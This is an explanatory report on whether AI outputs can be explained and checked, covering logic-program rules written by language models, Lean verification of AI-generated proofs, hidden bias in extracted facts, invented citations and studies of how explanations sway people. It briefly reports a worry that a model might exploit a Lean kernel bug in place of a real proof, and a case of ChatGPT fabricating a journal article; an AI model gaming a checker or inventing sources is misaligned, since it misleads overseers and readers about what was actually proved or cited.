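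A model can also write the rules. In Dávila Quintero's *Decompiling Language Models into Logic Programs* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 produced the rules "skip if long" and "read if short" from four examples of messages that someone had read or skipped. These rules fit all four examples, but so does a rule to skip any message that is long or a follow-up, because none of the examples is a short follow-up. For a short follow-up, an engine could prove "read" from Claude's rules and "skip" from the alternative, and both proofs would be valid.

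Doug Lenat's Cyc project could already trace its own reasoning. It understood English fairly well, but often not well enough, and not as well as chatbots such as ChatGPT. Lenat and Marcus therefore proposed that language models translate sentences into Cyc's logical language. They asked GPT-3 to translate a question that began "Did you touch a blue object" and included a place and a date. The translation looked nearly correct at first, but it said that the date touched the object, and it left out "you".

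They thought Cyc might be able to repair such output, and would check whether it could already prove or disprove each new statement. To train the translator, they proposed that Cyc put one of its existing statements into English, the language model translate the English back, and Cyc correct the result against the original. Cyc's general knowledge could probably catch an error such as a date that touches things, but it would be much less help with a mistranslation that makes perfect sense.

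### A valid proof from a misread "unless"

Suppose a bank has this policy: "Refuse anyone who earns under 1,200 euros a month or has missed a payment, unless they have been a customer for ten years." The bank means the exception to cover both grounds for refusal. A language model takes it to cover only missed payments, and writes:

```
refuse(X) if income(X, I) and I < 1200
refuse(X) if missed_payment(X) and not customer_ten_years(X)
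```

Ana earns 900 euros a month and has been a customer for twelve years. The engine refuses her and prints this proof tree:

```
Refuse Ana
    Ana earns 900 euros a month
    900 is less than 1,200
```

Every step is valid, and the tree faithfully shows how the engine reached its answer. But the first rule should also have included "not customer_ten_years(X)", so the bank's policy doesn't justify refusing Ana. The tree doesn't mention the exception, so Ana has no reason to point out how long she has been a customer.

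The solver wouldn't return an error message, because the program runs. Dávila Quintero suggests that the Prolog interpreter could act as a strict validator to deal with plausible but incorrect logic. An interpreter can reject code that breaks the rules of Prolog, but it can't check whether the code matches what the bank meant.

A person at the bank could find the mistake by reading the rules in English. Fixed templates like MYCIN's would be a safer way to produce that English than a language model, which might just repeat the policy's wording. The bank could also run the program on past applicants whose correct outcomes it knows, or have several models translate the policy and look for applicants on whom they disagree. That would probably reveal the ambiguity, unless all the models misread the sentence the same way.

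The bank has to check its rules only once, but each applicant brings new facts to check. Suppose one rule requires "stable employment", and a language model decides whether Ana has it by reading her application letter. If the model decides she does not, the proof tree will contain "Ana does not have stable employment" as a fact. If her postcode swayed the model's reading, it still influences the decision through that fact, and the proof tree does not show it. To find out, the bank would have to run the model on the letter again with a different postcode and see whether the facts change.

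### Why a proof checker can ignore the author

With a proof assistant, the model writes the whole argument, and the checker has to confirm only that each step is allowed. This is a complete Lean proof that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement, and the rest is the proof. The name `h` stands for the assumption that P and Q hold, so `h.1` is a proof of P and `h.2` is a proof of Q. The statement requires a proof of Q followed by a proof of P, and the kernel accepts the proof because it gives them in that order. If `h.1` came first, the kernel would reject the proof, because `h.1` proves P where the statement requires a proof of Q.

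Longer proofs use shortcuts, which a large and complicated part of Lean expands into small steps like these for the kernel to check. The kernel's result depends only on the statement and the proof, so it is the same whether a famous mathematician wrote the proof or a language model guessed it.

This makes Lean useful for judging language models. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* announces a benchmark of 492 open conjectures about number sequences, in which a model can settle a conjecture only by proving it or its negation in Lean. The best model settled 147 on a budget of $50 per attempt.

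The kernel is a program and can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some people worried that a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, hasn't seen a model try this without being told to. Still, The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious code and recommends extra checks for them. One of the main precautions is to run several independently written kernels, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote a formally verified checker.

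The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found it with Claude's help and announced it in November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any person could read. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that dozens of people compiled the code and that every kernel accepted it. One kernel took 28 minutes with 80 processor threads. The statement of the hypothesis takes one line and was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have misstated it.

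Not everyone can run such a check. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, says Anthropic asked him to look at Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### What exactly did the model prove?

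In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. A day later it withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the 722 came with Lean code, but Buzzard notes that the three withdrawn manuscripts did not. We should expect this, because Lean's kernel would reject an argument broken by a sign error.

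The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). But he expects some errors, possibly serious, among the majority that lack Lean proofs. All the manuscripts came from the same model, so a checked proof of one result gives little reason to trust another without one.

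A manuscript's Lean code does not always prove its main theorem. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that have Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

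A formal statement can also look right and be wrong. Buzzard gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In English, the statement is that if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Someone would soon notice this mistake, because no proof of the statement would pass the kernel. It would be worse if the statement covered only n = 3, because that theorem is true and has a valid proof but is only a tiny part of what Fermat claimed.

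Some statements are themselves too long to check easily. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the terms in the statement, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, since a slip in defining one of the groups would probably make the theorem false, but a successful proof would not reveal a slip that made the theorem easier to prove.

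People can also disagree about whether a correct formal statement answers the question. OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which is part of a million-dollar prize problem about the mathematics behind particle physics. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the Lean code establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official problem description explicitly excludes unless further results accompany it. Running Lean's kernel again can't settle this dispute, because it concerns what the prize problem asks for.

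### Proofs about software

The same question of what to prove arises with software. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, from the Ukrainian news site РБК-Украина, describes a project in which Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from the libraries' fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails. It turned these into mathematical specifications and wrote proofs that 239 library entry points would not crash under stated conditions. Another proof assistant, Rocq, checked the proofs.

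The work found hundreds of bugs that ordinary testing had missed. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Claude repaired the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the repaired code.

These are strong grounds for a narrow claim. The proofs cover only single-threaded programs for one type of processor, running in a model of Linux, and only the properties in the specifications. An image decoder that returned a black square for every file would satisfy a specification that only ruled out crashes. For a compression library, a more useful specification is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. In *Lean*, De Moura (2026) reports that an AI system with no special training in theorem proving rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved the new code correct for every possible input.

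Language models can write specifications too, but it isn't always clear whether they are right. ScienceToStartup summarises a 2026 study in which Claude wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark. Its specifications passed the benchmark's own, stricter test on 81.3% of the problems that were free of errors.

### A proof is not a record of the search

A machine-checked proof doesn't explain how the model found it. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and then 17 hours to produce the Lean code that formalises and verifies the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. OpenAI also published 722 AI-generated manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, but released summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 families,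 according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, which found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes problem does not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code still solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians can accept the theorem because of the code, but they still have to check the paper's argument themselves.

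An explanation matters to mathematicians who want to learn from a proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A Lean proof would show him that the result was true, but it might not show him why.

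A provider can also prove something about the process without explaining it. FlashProve, a prototype by Anthropic and several partners, produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. A customer could use it to confirm that a provider had not substituted a cheaper model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds, although generating replies this way needs about 72 times as much computing. Ana could use such a proof to confirm which model refused her, but not to find out why it did or whether the refusal was right.

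### Questions nobody can state formally

Most questions people ask language models have no formal statement that everyone would accept. Suppose a patient asks whether to have a knee operation. To state this question as a theorem, someone would have to decide how many weeks of pain after surgery are worth an extra year of comfortable walking, and patients differ on that. A programmer could formalise a hospital's guideline instead, but the theorem would then be that the guideline recommends surgery, which leaves open whether the guideline is right for this patient.

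Legal questions are often partly formal. A program can prove that someone applied before a deadline, but not that they are of "good character". A language model combined with a logic engine could leave such vague conditions for a person to judge, as Sergot and colleagues' program did. This is more honest than letting the model decide them and list its decisions as facts. But for a question such as which school would suit a particular child, almost the whole answer would consist of such conditions.

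### Citations and calculations

When the process behind an answer cannot be explained, a model can still offer grounds that a reader can partly check, such as a citation. Lenat and Marcus describe a doctor who asked ChatGPT for the source of an unexpected answer. ChatGPT cited an article, naming a real medical journal and researchers who had published there. The doctor looked for the article and found that it did not exist.

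Invented references have since become more common in published research. Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, according to Retraction Watch. They found that about one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. The sharpest rise coincided with the spread of AI writing tools, although the audit can't show that a model invented any particular reference.

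A program can easily look up whether a paper exists, and often whether a journal has retracted it. The AI Incident Database describes a test of GPT-4o, an older model, in which such a lookup would have helped. Researchers asked the model questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. It referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three.

Checking whether a genuine paper supports the claim takes more work. The reader has to compare the paper with the claim, and may need medical training to judge whether a trial on young men applies to an elderly woman. Even if all five papers cited in an answer support it, the reader can't tell from the list whether the model left out ten that disagree. Readers can therefore use citations to reject a bad answer more easily than to confirm a good one.

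Suppose a bank uses a model to reject Ana's loan application, and the explanation she receives states that the payments would be 450 euros a month, which is 50% of her income, and that the bank's published limit is 40%. She can redo the division, compare the income figure with her payslip and look up the limit. This explanation gives her much more to check than "income too low" would.

If the bank applies the limit to everyone, the refusal follows from its policy, whatever went on inside the model. But if the bank waives the limit for applicants from wealthier postcodes, Ana's calculation would still be correct, and she would need to see other people's applications to discover the waiver.

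## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

A bank can give Ana figures to check, but they help her only if she understands them and can use them to tell a good refusal from a bad one. Researchers asked people whether they wanted explanations well before testing whether explanations improved decisions.

### What doctors asked for

In 1980, Randy Teach and MYCIN's Edward Shortliffe surveyed doctors about computer programs that give medical advice. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, report the answers of 146 doctors, who rated the importance of 15 possible features on a scale from −2 to +2. These are some of the averages:

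| The program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its decisions to doctors | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display common sense | 0.75 |
| simulate doctors' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

Doctors ranked explanation first of the 15 items. This doesn't mean that they cared more about explanations than about accuracy, because the two items about mistakes describe a program that *never* makes any. A doctor could reject that demand as unrealistic and still want a very accurate program. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would accept a program as good as a human expert, as long as it also had other abilities, such as explaining itself.

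The sample was not typical of American doctors. Of the 146 respondents, 85 had enrolled in a course on medical computing. The other 61 were the 41% who replied out of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors. Teach and Shortliffe acknowledge that they can't generalise with certainty to the whole country, but they see no reason to expect markedly different results from a national survey.

They advised designers to build programs that justify their advice in "understandable and persuasive" terms. A false explanation can be both.

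### Winning over auditors

*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) tested how explanations affect people's attitudes. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system that offered traces, justifications and explanations of its strategy. A justification gives the reason behind a step, much like the support knowledge that Clancey found missing from MYCIN's rules. The explanations made the system's advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most.

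So Clancey's students were not the only people who wanted more than the rules. Ye and Johnson expect similar results in other fields where experts make important judgements that nobody can easily verify. But greater acceptance is an improvement only if the advice is right, and in those fields people would find it hardest to notice that a persuasive explanation supported a mistake.

Four years later, *Explanations from intelligent systems* (Gregor and Benbasat, 1999) still described the potential benefits of explanations as poorly understood.

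### Michie's standard

In 1988, the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a way to measure one benefit of explanations. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes his three grades of learning system. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbols, such as rules. An ultra-strong learner also teaches its rules to people, who then perform better than they would by studying the data alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that this last criterion makes explanation an empirical question.

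Muggleton and colleagues ran what they call the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning. They took the relation "grandparent", in which X is linked to some Z and Z is linked to Y, and disguised it as a property in a made-up chemistry. A program called Metagol learned the property's rules from examples and wrote them as a logic program. Twenty-two students tried to work out the rules from the same examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.8 out of 7 on questions about the property before they saw Metagol's rules and 5.2 afterwards. Another 21 students, who saw the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.3, so practice can explain only part of the improvement.

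This standard is fairly easy to meet, because it compares people who have the rules with people who have to guess them. The students also had a good background in Prolog. Still, the result shows that people could use what the program had learned.

In another experiment, Muggleton and colleagues found that people understood logic programs better when the programs used familiar words such as "father" instead of meaningless names. Both versions had the same rules, so they were equally faithful.

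### When a correct explanation does harm

Two years later, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, found that learned rules can also make people perform worse. They disguised noughts and crosses as a game about islands and resources, so that players wouldn't recognise it. A program learned how to win in one, two or three moves. Its rules use the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty:

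- **One move:** complete a line.
- **Two moves:** make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
- **Three moves:** make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that when your opponent blocks it, you are in a position to win in two moves.

The main comparison involved 58 people from an online platform whose scores on a first test were neither very high nor very low. Half practised on examples with the correct moves marked. The other half also received explanations based on the learned rules. On a second test, the explanations helped people find two-move wins and made no clear difference to one-move wins, but people who had received them did worse on three-move wins. The three-move rule was correct and the explanation matched it, so inaccuracy did not cause the harm.

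Ai and colleagues explain these results with a "cognitive window". A rule helps only if it is small enough for people to learn and takes less mental effort to use than solving the problem without it. The one-move rule saves no effort, because players can just look for a line to complete. The three-move rule has seven parts when written out in full, but the online participants could describe only about two of them. This explanation is plausible, but Ai and colleagues estimated the limit on what people could learn from the same experiment they used to test the theory. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect, perhaps because many adults already played well.

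### Explanations that language models rate highly

In those experiments, people wrote or adapted the text that explained the rules. *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) used text written by language models instead. The task was to find the one faulty component in a circuit, and a program had learned to choose the test that splits the suspect components most evenly. With eight suspects, a test that separates four from four always leaves four, while one that separates one from seven usually leaves seven.

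The researchers used models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to turn the learned program into plain English. Other runs of these models, and a third model, rated these explanations higher than the handmade templates from earlier studies, including the island game study. Experts then checked the highest-rated explanations and chose which to use.

The trial compared 40 people who learned from examples alone, 62 who also read the models' explanations and 42 who read short explanations by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits, or on two related tasks about blocked water pipes and searching a list. Among the 56 people who had done better on their first attempt, those who read the experts' explanations outperformed both other groups on circuits, while those who read the models' explanations did no better than those who learned from examples alone.

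The researchers describe this second analysis as exploratory, so it is only weak evidence that experts explain better than models. In the main analysis, the experts' explanations didn't help either. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may write explanations that people learn more from. But high ratings did not lead to better learning, which should worry developers who use language models to grade explanations.

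### Trust, accuracy and spotting errors

When people are deciding whether to accept a particular answer, rather than learning a rule, researchers can measure how often they follow the system, how often they end up with the right answer, and how many of the system's errors they catch. An explanation can improve one of these measures and worsen another.

Suppose a program gives yes-or-no advice and is right in 70 of 100 cases. Without explanations, people follow 80% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. They get 56 cases right by following the program and 12 by rejecting its errors, for a total of 68. With explanations, they follow 90% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice, so they get 63 + 9 = 72 cases right. Trust and accuracy both rise, but people catch only 9 of the 30 errors instead of 12. If the program were right only half the time, the same change in behaviour would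 not improve accuracy, which would be 60% with or without explanations.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked each of 320 people to judge either whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The model was right about 70% of the time.

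The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the model more often when it gave an explanation, whether the model was right or wrong. This effect was small. The type of explanation accounted for about 3% of the variation in how often people followed the model. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

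Experiments with pattern recognisers have had similar results. According to Marusich and colleagues, explanations based on rules or feature importance typically don't improve people's decisions, although this may depend on the task. They also describe a study in which language models turned SHAP values into stories, which 93% of general users found more convincing than the SHAP values alone. But a story based on SHAP values has the same faults as the values. For the two loan programs that gave income and postcode equal shares, such a story could convince an applicant that a higher income would help when it wouldn't.

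In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, LIME helped people choose between classifiers. But an explanation may reveal a classifier's general flaws without showing whether a particular prediction is wrong.

### Do fluent explanations hide wrong answers?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who couldn't easily check the answers themselves. They gave high-school graduates difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek R1's answers. Each person judged eight answers, of which four were wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. There were 25 people in each of five groups. The share of wrong answers that each group accepted follows from the paper's other figures:

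| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| answer and chain of thought | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| answer and summary of the chain of thought | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| answer and arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative. The chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 2, so people's judgements became more accurate. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5 points, but that is about five extra mistakes among the roughly 100 wrong answers each group saw, which could easily be due to chance.

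The paper's introduction also states that explanations significantly increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But this share was highest, at 47%, among people who saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues attribute this to this group's limited knowledge of the subjects, but everyone in the study had similarly limited knowledge.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that explanations helped people answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. People who saw a language model's explanations got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its predictions. They were also more likely to reach the right answer when the prediction was wrong, but still did so less than half the time.

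The results may differ because a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check an explanation's argument, including any claim that one statement follows from another. An explanation of why a student will probably fail may mention short study hours and past absences, but the reader can't tell from these facts whether the student failed.

Showing arguments on both sides may help people catch errors. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, though again only slightly fewer than people who saw just the answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports an exploratory analysis in which people who saw a model's arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when the model's own guess was wrong. But it found no evidence that people who discussed a question with the model were more accurate than the model alone.

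Palod and colleagues also cite a study in which people who saw one explanation at a time found answers just as trustworthy when the explanations were unfaithful as when they were genuine. In another study they cite, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong answers.

### What European law requires

A customer in Austria, whom the court documents call CK, wanted a mobile phone contract for 10 euros a month. The operator refused because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had used an automated assessment to rate her credit standing as insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment, and the dispute went to the EU's highest court as case C-203/22.

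The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" (summarised in the Court's *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). CK must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used, and how.

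In this report's terms, the Court of Justice of the European Union requires a process explanation that is faithful and that the customer can understand. The Court's more detailed summary adds that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. A national court may find it sufficient for the company to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

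Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* explains that, under the ruling, if the result Dun & Bradstreet gave CK differed from its actual assessment, the company must explain how it reached the actual assessment. A company also can't refuse to explain just because the information is a trade secret. It must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

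Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, a category that includes most credit scoring, and the decision significantly affects someone. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions that a person makes with a system's help. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as credit scoring, so for now the data protection rules are probably more useful to a rejected applicant.

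### Who could describe the procedure actually applied?

A bank that used a logic program or production rules could meet the Court's standard if it kept the proof or trace and gave the applicant a short, accurate version of it. A scorecard is easier to explain because the bank can list the applicant's data, the points for each item and the threshold.

With a neural classifier, the bank would have an exact record that nobody could read and attributions that might mislead. It could still rerun the network with different data and tell the applicant, for example, that she would have got the loan with an income of 1,300 euros. This would be true of the network even if the bank couldn't describe the calculation. She still wouldn't know how the network used the rest of her data, and a national court would have to decide whether that explanation was enough.

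A language model's stated reasons would not be enough on their own, because they may not describe what produced the decision. The bank could test altered applications here too, but it would need to run each one several times, because the model's answers can vary by chance. A reconstruction like RIETO's might show that the refusal was reasonable, but it wouldn't describe the procedure the bank had applied.

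If a language model turns Ana's letter into facts for a logic engine, the bank can describe exactly what the engine did with those facts, but it would still have to explain how the model arrived at them.
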